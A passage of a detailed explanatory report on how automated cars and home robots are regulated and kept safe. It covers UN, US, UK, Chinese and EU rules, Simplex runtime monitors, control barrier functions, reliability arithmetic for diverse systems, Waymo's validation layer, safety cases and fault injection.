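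In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON that it developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly models when a person would react. ReD also chooses between braking, swerving and doing both, and revises the choice as the situation changes. Waymo says ReD can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether, which Koopman found missing.

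*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying model. The simulated driver judges the distance and speed of other vehicles from how large they look and how fast they grow, as a person does, and so misses small differences in speed far away. It then simulates many paths that another vehicle might take, favouring those that obey the rules of the road. At each moment it compares the situation with its goals, which include making progress, staying in lane and keeping a safe margin. When enough surprise has built up, it drops its plan and looks for a better one. The model also includes a delay of 0.2 seconds for moving a foot between the pedals.

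Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match how people behave when a car ahead brakes suddenly and when an oncoming car cuts across the lane. They report that, with the same settings, the model also closely reproduced human behaviour in a third situation, where another car fails to give way at a junction. This is good evidence of how people respond to another vehicle's sudden movements. But none of the three situations involves a child hidden behind a parked car, so they are weak evidence of how early a careful driver would have slowed down outside the school.

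*Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) also finds that simulation tests across the field focus on avoiding collisions and lack a full way to assess good driving. It proposes a framework that scores everyday behaviour as well.

### Can a good average excuse a bad act?

Koopman has argued for several years, partly in work with the law professor William Widen, that a low average crash rate does not excuse a machine that drives negligently. If a motorist runs a red light and kills someone, thirty years of safe driving are no defence. Koopman and Widen want the law to hold a computer driver to the same duty of care as a human driver, and to make the manufacturer responsible for any breach.

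Average risk can also fall while risk shifts from one group to another. For example, 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians might die each year in a city. If automated cars replaced all human drivers, those numbers might change to 50 and 30. Total deaths would fall by 20, so the fleet would have a positive risk balance, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 50 per cent. Pedestrians would bear this added risk without having chosen to use the technology or benefiting from the greater safety inside the cars.

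Those who judge safety by average outcomes reply that every death counts equally. Withdrawing the fleet would save ten pedestrians a year but kill thirty people in cars. Courts can compensate victims of negligence without taking the cars off the road. Insurers already judge safety this way. Axios reports that the online insurer Lemonade cut its rate by 50 per cent after examining Tesla's data on its driver-assistance system.

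The reply is persuasive when the only choice is between this fleet and human drivers. Usually the company could also repair the fault that makes the cars dangerous to pedestrians, but it has little reason to do so once the fleet's average is good enough to pass. Regulators can also detect negligent acts sooner than they can measure death rates, which takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. A sensible regulator would therefore require a good average and still investigate a car that drives past a school too fast.

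### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for cars that do all the driving themselves. The rules come as two similar texts, one for each of two treaties. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries such as the United States, where no authority approves a car before sale.

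Neither text binds manufacturers everywhere yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, but the official notice for Regulation 185, dated 30 July, gives a later date (United Nations, 2026). The treaty's parties have six months to object, and the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. Under the other treaty, each country follows its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and gives written notice if it decides it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

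The rules combine two of the thresholds. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, a system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human. To show this, a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, an organised way of handling safety from design until the last car is retired. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe, supported by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. After sale, it must monitor the cars and report safety problems, and each car must store data for investigators.

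There are few fixed tests to pass, as the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). The requirements for driving itself are general. For example, the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". General requirements suit learned models, because a developer can train a model to do well on a short list of known tests without making it safe elsewhere. The drawback is that the result depends on how well the authority can judge a long technical argument written by the company that wants approval.

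Manufacturers also choose which human driver to compare their cars with. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed text for the official guidance, treats the competent and careful driver as a general standard for comparison. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, using a reference driver, a set of expected behaviours or both, and no method would count as better than another. One company could therefore compare its car with a driver who slows down near a school, and another with a driver who only reacts quickly.

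SAE International has proposed that a performance problem count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The drafting group has left remote assistance for later. In October the European Commission proposed that manufacturers also have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The first version left this out, which is a notable omission for software that runs in thousands of identical cars.

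### The United States and California

Before selling a model, American carmakers themselves certify that it meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which must be specific and objective. Sidley notes that the federal government has no such standard for automated driving. A carmaker can therefore sell a self-driving system in a vehicle with a normal steering wheel and pedals without showing a federal official that the system drives well. A vehicle without those controls may need an exemption, as Zoox's robotaxi did. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) covers exemptions for commercial use.

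The federal check comes after vehicles are in use. If the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, it can require a recall, which for software usually means an update. It opened an investigation of the Santa Monica crash five days later, and plans to examine whether the car was appropriately cautious in a school zone. This system's weakness is that people have to be exposed to a defect before NHTSA can find it.

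Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its own law. But NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance, and in October it listed possible chapters on safety cases, safety management systems and remote assistance, among other topics (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A bill introduced in Congress in February 2026 would give NHTSA clearer powers and replace the states' separate rules.

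California has the best-known of those state rules. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless cars there. The department's main sanctions used to be suspending or revoking the permit, which are drastic steps for a fault that appears only in heavy rain or on one kind of road. Since April 2026 it has also been able to restrict a fleet, for example by limiting how many cars it has, or where, how fast and in what weather they drive. Because a driverless car has no driver to ticket, the police can send the company a notice of the offence instead.

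### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the roads as a whole should be safer than they would be without those vehicles. A fleet that made the roads safer overall but drove less safely than a careful and competent person would meet only the second aim.

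The Act also makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. Ministers planned to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that China's representative told a working party of the UN forum in January 2026 that China's own regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed requirements. Most Chinese drivers use Level 2 assistance, where the person remains responsible and the danger is that they stop paying attention. In 2025 the industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise such systems as self-driving and not to use customers to test unfinished versions. Manufacturers must also register software updates with the authorities. In September 2025 the ministry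 drafted a mandatory standard, planned to start in January 2027 for new models, that would require cars to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes on the road. The standard would also add set tests on tracks and public roads, which is closer to traditional car regulation than the UN's approach.

### Robots in the home

In most places, no official examines a household robot before it is sold. In the European Union, the main change comes on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive. An outside body will then have to assess any machine that uses a self-evolving learned model for a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping. The manufacturer's own risk assessment will also have to cover behaviour the machine develops after it goes on sale.

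The regulation excludes household appliances that EU rules for electrical or radio equipment already cover, such as the typical robot vacuum. Garden machines have traditionally counted as machinery, so the regulation probably covers robot mowers. A humanoid robot that cleans the kitchen and carries toys upstairs does not fit neatly into either group, and its maker may have an interest in calling it an appliance.

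The EU's AI Act adds further duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, including risk management and human oversight. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The later date applies to home robots that the high-risk rules cover.

A new EU directive on product liability may matter sooner to people who are injured. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and in some cases can presume a defect if the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one. This helps when the fault lies in a learned model that even its developer cannot interpret.

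The United States has no dedicated regime for home robots. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek the recall of a dangerous product, but otherwise an injured person mostly has to sue. A product-liability lawyer writing for Mondaq finds that none of the three usual claims fits well. A claim of defective design is difficult if the robot keeps learning, because the design that caused the injury may not be the one the company sold. For a manufacturing defect, such as a failed sensor, the victim may have to work out which of several suppliers made the faulty part. The lawyer thinks failure to warn may be the most practical claim, for instance if the company did not say that the robot cannot reliably tell a child from an adult.

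Insurance may not fill the gap. A homeowner's policy might pay for a visitor's injury, but a cyber policy usually excludes injuries to people. The manufacturer's policy may not have been written for a product that changes its behaviour after sale. According to the lawyer, most companies seem to assume that their existing cover is enough, and they may keep assuming so until the first large verdicts over home robots.

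## How can a model that nobody can read be kept within safe limits?

Engineers try to block a dangerous action before the machine carries it out, whereas laws and insurance policies mostly settle who pays after someone has been hurt. Nobody can find the rule about pedestrians in a learned model's weights, but a separate program can test each action the model proposes. For example, if the model proposes continuing at 50 km/h for the next half second, a few lines of physics are enough to calculate where the car would end up.

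### The Simplex design

The standard arrangement is called Simplex, and the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered it in the 1990s. An early paper on it, from 1998, dealt with upgrading control software safely while a machine was running. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper that Sha co-wrote, describe the design as a high-performance controller that nobody can verify, paired with a simple backup that engineers can. With a learned model in the main role, the machine repeats this cycle many times a second:

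1. The learned model proposes an action, such as a path and speed for the next moment.
2. A runtime monitor predicts where that action would leave the machine, and tests whether the fallback controller could still keep it safe from there.
3. If so, the machine carries out the action. If not, the fallback controller takes over, usually by braking.

The monitor has to test the state an action would lead to, because by the time the present state looks dangerous it may be too late to prevent harm. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. Its fallback controller needs half a second to respond and then slows the car by 4 m/s every second. The car covers 10 metres before it starts to slow and another 50 metres while braking, so the fallback controller must take over at least 60 metres from the lorry. If the monitor waits until the lorry is 30 metres away, the car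 hits it at about 56 km/h, even though the monitor detected the danger and the brakes worked.

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) measured the effect of late switching on a simulated car. They gave the car faulty high-level commands, which made it skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or run out of time. Without a monitor, the car completed 44 per cent of its missions. A monitor that tested only the current state detected 41 per cent of the faults, but the completion rate stayed at 44 per cent because the monitor often intervened after the mission had already failed. A monitor that predicted the consequences of each command raised the rate to 73 per cent.

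In the safety argument for Simplex, Bansal and colleagues assume that the machine starts in a safe set of states, that from every state in the set the fallback controller has an action that keeps the machine in the set, and that the monitor never approves an unsafe action. The machine then begins and ends each cycle in the safe set, however long it runs. They assume nothing about the learned model, so the argument holds however well or badly the model performs.

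### Why a simple checker is worth so much

Two complex systems tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so engineers cannot multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail together. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found an exception when one of the two is simple enough that it may contain no dangerous fault. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its main shutdown system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly call it faultless, but its backup was hard-wired and far simpler.

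Littlewood and Rushby call a checker perfect if it will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. Engineers cannot be certain that a checker is perfect, but they can estimate the probability that it is not. The chance that both systems fail when they are needed is then at most

p(main system fails) × p(checker is imperfect)

The probability that the main system fails can be multiplied by the probability that the checker is imperfect. Whether the checker is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, so a failure of the main system on a particular morning is no evidence about it. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two camera systems would be less safe, because glare may make both fail at the same moment. Littlewood and Rushby also make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect checker fails every time the main system does.

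In their worked example, the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and the checker has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure per demand. They add another 1 in 100,000 for causes that could defeat both systems, such as a shared misunderstanding of the requirements, for a total of 2 in 100,000. Engineers could support the main system's figure with a few thousand tests and the checker's by analysing a small program thoroughly. Improving both systems soon stops helping. If both figures were 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the allowance for common causes would keep the total at about 1 in 100,000.

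Cars and robots act continuously, so the same reasoning gives a rate per hour. Suppose a learned model proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, and its monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the two gives one dangerous failure per million hours. If the model and the monitor also share a camera that fails once in 100,000 hours and blinds both, the total rises to eleven dangerous failures per million hours, ten of them caused by the camera.

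The product is also easy to misread when a million cars carry the same monitor. The 1 in 1,000 is the probability that the monitor's design is imperfect, not the share of cars with a faulty monitor. If the design is imperfect, every car has the same flaw, and the fleet's failure rate could be as high as one per 1,000 hours. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the argument, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, to "quasi-perfect" monitors, which may contain faults but hardly ever fail. Both versions of the argument require a simple monitor, so a large learned model is a poor candidate.

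### A rule for following distance

One of the best-known checks for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) aims to express the legal duty to take reasonable care in mathematical form. It turns five common-sense rules into formulas: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

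For the rule about hitting someone from behind, they imagine that the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, may even be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes less hard than the car in front. The smallest safe gap is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b₁ − v₂² / 2b₂

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration while it responds, b₁ is the least braking that the rear car will then apply, and b₂ is the hardest braking expected of the front car. If the result is negative, the gap is zero.

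In one example, two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, one behind the other. The front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s². While responding, it travels 10.4 metres and speeds up to 21.5 m/s, and it needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so to avoid a collision the gap must be at least 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

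When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must brake at no less than b₁, as the formula assumes, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that follows this rule never hits the one in front. A crash can happen only once the gap is too small, and the required braking then either restores a safe gap or stops the car before a crash. The monitor can apply the rule to each nearby car separately and obey the strictest limit, so the calculation stays manageable in heavy traffic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification study of the model, gives similar proofs for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching head-on.

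The proof holds only while the assumed numbers do, and they make a large difference:

| Change to the example | Required gap at 72 km/h |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 68 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 63 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 24 m |

If the front car can brake harder than the formula assumes, the rear car may hit it. If engineers assume the worst about every car, their own car leaves gaps so large that other drivers keep pulling into them, and it has to brake each time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values in the formula, since those values determine how much risk everyone on the road accepts.

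The model also guarantees less than its name suggests. A car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop other cars from steering into it, so the model is meant only to ensure that the car never causes a crash. The rule about limited visibility depends just as heavily on assumptions. To apply it beside a queue of cars outside a school, someone must decide how fast a hidden child might run into the road. Assuming a higher speed protects more children but slows traffic to a crawl past every parked van.

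### Control barrier functions

The following-distance rule sorts situations into safe and dangerous. A control barrier function, which is more common in robotics, yields the smallest correction that keeps the machine safe. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. The monitor then allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive number that the engineers pick. The margin may shrink, but the less of it remains, the more slowly it must shrink, so it never drops below zero.

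Suppose a home robot is rolling along a hallway towards someone standing still, and must stay at least half a metre away. If x is the distance between them in metres, then h = x − 0.5. At speed v, the robot reduces h by v metres each second, so the condition becomes v ≤ γ(x − 0.5). With γ = 1 per second, the robot may travel at up to 1.5 m/s when 2 metres away, 0.5 m/s at 1 metre and 0.1 m/s at 0.6 metres. If the learned model proposes 1 m/s throughout, the monitor allows that speed at 2 metres and cuts it to 0.5 m/s at 1 metre.

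A real robot cannot change speed instantly. If its maximum deceleration is b, it needs v²/2b metres to stop, so h becomes x − 0.5 − v²/2b. The condition now limits the robot's acceleration to b(γh/v − 1). With b = 1 m/s², a robot moving at 1 m/s may hold its speed when it is 2 metres from the person, but not increase it. At 1.5 metres it must brake at half strength. At 1 metre it must brake fully, and it then stops half a metre from the person.

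People in hallways also move. If the person is 1 metre away and walking towards the robot at 1 m/s, the simpler version of the condition requires the robot to back away at 0.5 m/s. If there is a wall behind it, the robot has no permitted action. Engineers have to prevent these situations beforehand, for example by making the robot slow down before it enters a narrow space.

### Can developers retrain the model freely?

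These designs are attractive mainly because the safety argument covers only the monitor and the fallback controller, so a developer could retrain the model every week without redoing that argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a draft with proofs but no experiments, sets out conditions under which this is true and shows that a common way of using monitors violates them.

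Many planners suggest another manoeuvre after a monitor rejects one. Suppose the monitor wrongly approves 5 per cent of dangerous manoeuvres, its errors are independent, and every manoeuvre the planner suggests is dangerous. The chance that the monitor approves at least one is 40 per cent after ten suggestions and 92 per cent after fifty. A new version of the planner that suggests more alternatives would therefore make the same monitor less safe, even if the planner was not optimised to exploit the monitor's errors.

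Wan and colleagues propose that the monitor work out the complete set of permitted actions without relying on anything the model reports. A barrier function naturally provides such a set, for example "any speed up to 0.5 m/s". Engineers must then limit the probability that the set contains any dangerous action. The model must control the brakes and steering only through the monitor, and the monitor must not relax its test when the model reports high confidence, since a retrained model might report high confidence all the time. If these conditions hold and the fallback controller has its own safety argument, the limit on risk is the same for every model, even one designed to cause harm, although a bad model triggers the fallback more often.

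An unexpected stop on a fast road can cause a crash, so the argument for the fallback controller has to cover however many stops a bad model might trigger. Littlewood and Rushby's formula also includes the model's failure rate. If retraining makes dangerous proposals ten times as frequent, their upper limit on the overall failure rate rises almost tenfold, unless shared causes already account for most of it. Wan and colleagues avoid this by relying entirely on the monitor, but then engineers must show that the monitor meets the target even with a bad model, which isn't feasible for most cars and robots. Developers can reasonably keep the argument for an unchanged monitor when they retrain the model, but they still need to test the new model.

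### When the monitor cannot see the danger

A monitor can only test an action against what the sensors report. Wan and colleagues prove that no monitor, however clever, can escape this limit. Let α be the chance that it permits a dangerous action, β the chance that it blocks the same action when it is safe, and δ a measure between 0 and 1 of how well the sensor data separate the two situations. Then

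α + β + δ ≥ 1

Suppose a camera faces a low sun, and its pictures of an empty road and of a road with a pedestrian are almost the same, with δ = 0.1. If the engineers require that the car drive on towards a pedestrian at most 1 per cent of the time, it can drive on at most 11 per cent of the time when the road is empty. Better sensors can raise this limit, but a better algorithm using the same pictures cannot. The car can also take an action that is safe in both situations, such as slowing to a speed from which it could stop in time if a pedestrian is there.

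Giving the monitor a different way of sensing makes it less likely to miss the same objects as the model. *Synergistic Simplex* builds on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, in which the monitor uses a laser scanner and a conventional geometric program with no learning. The program is certain to detect any obstacle at least kx + b metres high at a distance of x metres, where k and b depend on the scanner. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2, the program would be certain to detect obstacles 60 metres away only if they were at least 80 centimetres tall. Engineers can use these limits to calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

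This monitor cannot detect which lane an obstacle is in, so it brakes for harmless objects beside the road. Bansal and colleagues therefore let it use the learned model's lane markings. Safety engineers normally forbid this, but the paper proves that the original guarantee still holds if the borrowed information comes from a function that neither feeds into the model's obstacle detection nor depends on it. The researchers ran each design ten times in a driving simulator, using a learned model that missed a stationary obstacle every time.

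| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | Hit it in every run | Finished all 10 routes |
| With Perception Simplex | Stopped in every run | Finished 1 route |
| With Synergistic Simplex | Stopped in every run | Finished 7 routes |

The car with Perception Simplex was safe but so cautious that it was almost useless. In a separate simulator, the safety layer could send the planner data about the missed obstacle so the planner could find a way around it, and the car finished 29 of 39 routes.

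The guarantee is narrower than the results suggest. Bansal and colleagues assume that obstacles do not move, the sensors work and the lane markings are correct, and they call crossing traffic an open problem. They call lane detection and obstacle detection independent because neither uses the other's results, but both may still read the same camera. Glare on a bright winter morning could routinely confuse both, and the monitor may then place a stationary lorry in the next lane and only ease off the accelerator. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that when both functions fail, the risk is higher than with Perception Simplex, and they regard that case as outside the guarantee.

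### False alarms and badly chosen checks

A monitor adds a new way to fail, because it can intervene when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby calculate that if a false alarm is dangerous, engineers may need to show that the chance of the monitor ever raising one is only one in a million. If a false alarm only wakes a pilot or pauses a vacuum cleaner, a much weaker claim is enough. A false alarm that makes a car brake hard on a clear motorway is closer to the dangerous case.

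A monitor that works as designed can still cause harm if its designers chose the wrong thing to check. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. Designers can also overcorrect for false alarms. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. A separate computer was monitoring the fuel level, but another computer was programmed to ignore its warning unless both main fuel computers had failed.

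Littlewood and Rushby recommend that a monitor check properties taken directly from the safety case, such as how fuel should be distributed, because the detailed software requirements may be wrong. The monitor can still catch only violations of the properties it checks. In Tsai and Hariri's simulations, a Simplex monitor that tested for collisions and for leaving the road detected none of the faulty commands, and the car entered restricted areas as often as it did without a monitor. A robotaxi with such a monitor could drive past a police cordon without the monitor intervening.

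### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's robotaxis have a component that resembles a Simplex monitor. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, which Waymo published in August 2026, describes an independent onboard validation layer that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls the layer both "AI-based" and a "hard backstop", and says it incorporates reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

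Those two descriptions are hard to reconcile. A program can strictly enforce a physical limit, for instance by rejecting a turn too tight for the car's speed. But if a learned model decides whether an object ahead is a pedestrian or a shadow, the limit is only as reliable as that decision. Few engineers would call such a layer possibly perfect, so Littlewood and Rushby's multiplication does not apply. Waymo would have two good but imperfect systems, and would need to measure how often they fail together.

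The validation layer may also depend on the model it checks. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, Waymo explained that its model's World Decoder generates both the car's possible paths and "signals for trajectory validation". The model also produces lists of objects and road features, which Waymo says make safety checks possible while the car is driving. If the validation layer relies on those lists, a pedestrian missing from them is missing from both the plan and the check. The rule in *Synergistic Simplex* would forbid that arrangement, because an error early in the model could defeat both.

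Waymo calls the layer separate, but neither post makes clear whether it also has its own perception. A layer that relies on the model's perception can still catch planning mistakes, such as a path through a red light that the model has correctly detected, but it offers much less protection against perception failures. Waymo's posts also omit figures that would help outsiders judge the layer: how often it rejects a path, how many of those rejections are false alarms, and how many dangerous paths it has approved.

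### The dispute over end-to-end driving

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, argues that purely end-to-end systems fall short of the safety standard the company sets for a service of its size. According to the article, Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end models that they say are capable of humanlike reasoning. Waymo has tried such models, but its post contains no results. The company also has a commercial interest in the argument, since rules that call for long testing and extra safeguards would favour the firm with the longest record.

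The two sides use more similar methods than this suggests. Waymo replaced many small, specialised models with a few large ones because it found the collection unmaintainable, and it trains its main model end to end. Guan and colleagues call the term "end-to-end" overloaded and note that many research systems with that label keep safety filters. They still list safety assurance while driving as an open problem. Their survey excludes commercial systems whose makers publish too little technical detail to compare.

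An end-to-end model can also have a monitor. Bansal and colleagues tested their monitor design on such a model. They could read its lane-marking output and override its commands, but the model couldn't accept a warning about a missed obstacle and plan a new path, so the vehicle could only slow down or stop. A modular planner can use such a warning more easily.

An end-to-end model may propose dangerous actions less often if it retains details that hand-built interfaces would discard. That would lower the first factor in Littlewood and Rushby's product, and a simple monitor lowers the second. A maker that relies on the model alone has to demonstrate the entire failure rate by driving. For deaths, this takes hundreds of millions of miles, and the maker has to start again after a major retraining. End-to-end driving may well be safer on average, but that is harder to show without an independent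 check.

The choice of sensors raises the same problem. Waymo uses cameras to read signs and traffic lights, laser scanners to measure shape and distance, and radar, which works through heavy rain and fog, to measure speed. According to Axios, Tesla is relying on cameras alone. Cameras are cheap, and people drive mainly by sight. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who don't advocate pure learning, also warn that self-driving cars will never reach millions of people if their sensors and computers cost too much.

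A monitor in a camera-only car also relies on cameras, so glare that hides a pedestrian from the driving model will often hide her from the monitor too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent sensing systems to detect every object. They calculate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving could then support a target of one death per billion hours, but the calculation fails if the systems are not independent. A camera-only car could compensate by slowing down whenever its view is poor, but journeys would take longer and drivers behind it would get more frustrated.

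## How is a failsafe tested before people depend on it?

Before passengers rely on a monitor and a fallback controller, the manufacturer has to show that the whole car responds safely when something goes wrong. It makes this argument in a safety case, which must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given use in a given environment, according to the definition quoted in *Safe AI* (2022). A robotaxi company with a safety case for Phoenix would therefore need new evidence before running the same cars in Oslo in January.

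### One claim and the doubts about it

Bloomfield and Rushby divide a safety case into claims, evidence and argument. Claims are statements about the car or its surroundings, and evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claims, and it usually involves splitting a large claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test.

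Take the claim "the car will stop for a pedestrian hidden behind a van". As it stands, this is false, because no moving car can stop for someone who steps out half a metre in front of it. The engineers have to add limits. They might claim that on a dry street, a car passing a parked van at up to 30 km/h will stop before it hits a pedestrian who steps out at least 8 metres ahead. They could support this with four smaller claims:

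| Smaller claim | Possible evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car slows to 30 km/h before it reaches the van | Real and simulated drives past parked vans | It may not slow for a van parked at an odd angle |
| It detects the pedestrian within 0.2 seconds of her coming into view | Labelled recordings, track tests with a dummy | The recordings may include few children or dark coats |
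| It starts full braking within another 0.1 seconds | Timing measurements, deliberate faults | The computer may respond more slowly in a crowded scene |
| The brakes slow it by 8 m/s every second | Brake tests, failure data for the parts | The tyres may be worn |

If all four hold, the car travels 2.5 metres before braking and another 4.3 while braking, so it stops with 1.2 metres to spare. If detection takes 0.5 seconds instead of 0.2, it hits her at about 17 km/h. The claim depends heavily on how quickly a learned model responds to a partly visible person.

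Bloomfield and Rushby want a strong safety case to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would overturn it, and they want reviewers to argue against it. Reviewers should challenge the argument as well as the evidence. For example, all four smaller claims could be true and the car could still hit a child who runs diagonally towards it, because she would cover some of the 8 metres herself.

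### What the standards contribute

ISO 26262 helps with the brakes, wiring and computers behind the van claim, but much less with a learned model's misjudgements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the chipmaker Qualcomm. A Level 2 car lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on suitable motorways, but its perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable. Because the driver is still responsible for the car, the ISO 26262 analysis gave this function the lowest rating, which carries no special safety requirements. A second analysis, under ISO 21448, found that the same mistake could cause severe injuries, which drivers could usually but not always prevent.

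ISO 21448 covers this kind of performance insufficiency. Manufacturers look for conditions that trigger it, such as low sun. They then decide how much risk is acceptable and set test targets to match for each type of situation. For the van claim, one target might be a detection rate for children in dark coats at dusk. The method works only for situations someone has thought of or come across in testing. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the experiments behind such analyses as often massive but still incomplete.

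ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles, covers the learned model, including its training data and how engineers monitor it after release. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) points out that the specification assumes the manufacturer has already worked out safety requirements for the whole car, and gives no specific method for connecting those requirements to the model. This is a serious gap for the van claim. A developer may know that the model detects 98 per cent of pedestrians in test images, but the claim requires detection within 0.2 seconds of a person coming into view. The 2 per cent it misses could be distant figures on the pavement or children stepping out from behind vans.

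UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, sets requirements for the whole safety case, including for vehicles with learned models. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, it also has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, measurements that warn when a claim in the safety case may be failing. For example, a company might expect its cars to stay at least a metre away from pedestrians. If one car often gets closer, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case is probably wrong. UL 4600 sets no minimum detection rate for a learned model, so reviewers still have to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

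### Causing faults on purpose

The most direct way to test a failsafe is to cause the failure it should handle, which engineers call fault injection. They might unplug a camera, corrupt a number in memory, delay a message or cut the power to one of two braking computers. The maker of a robot mower can disconnect the lift sensor and check whether the blade stops.

Fault injection, which means causing faults deliberately, tests a failsafe much faster than waiting for faults to occur in driving. Suppose a braking computer develops a fault once in 10,000 hours, and its failsafe misses one fault in 1,000. The car then has a dangerous failure from this cause once in 10 million hours. Engineers would need about 30 million failure-free hours of driving to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than that. If they instead injected 3,000 faults and the failsafe caught them all,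 they could claim with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. This holds only if the injected faults resemble the real ones in kind and frequency.

A learned model can miss a pedestrian even when no part has failed. Engineers can imitate such errors by deleting a pedestrian from the list of detected objects for half a second, moving her two metres to the left, or repeatedly changing her label. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle, 5.6 seconds after its radar first detected her. Bloomfield and Rushby recount how the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never established a path for her because the label kept changing. A test that repeatedly changed a simulated pedestrian's label could have exposed this weakness, even if nobody knew why the classifier was inconsistent.

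### Track tests and recorded drives

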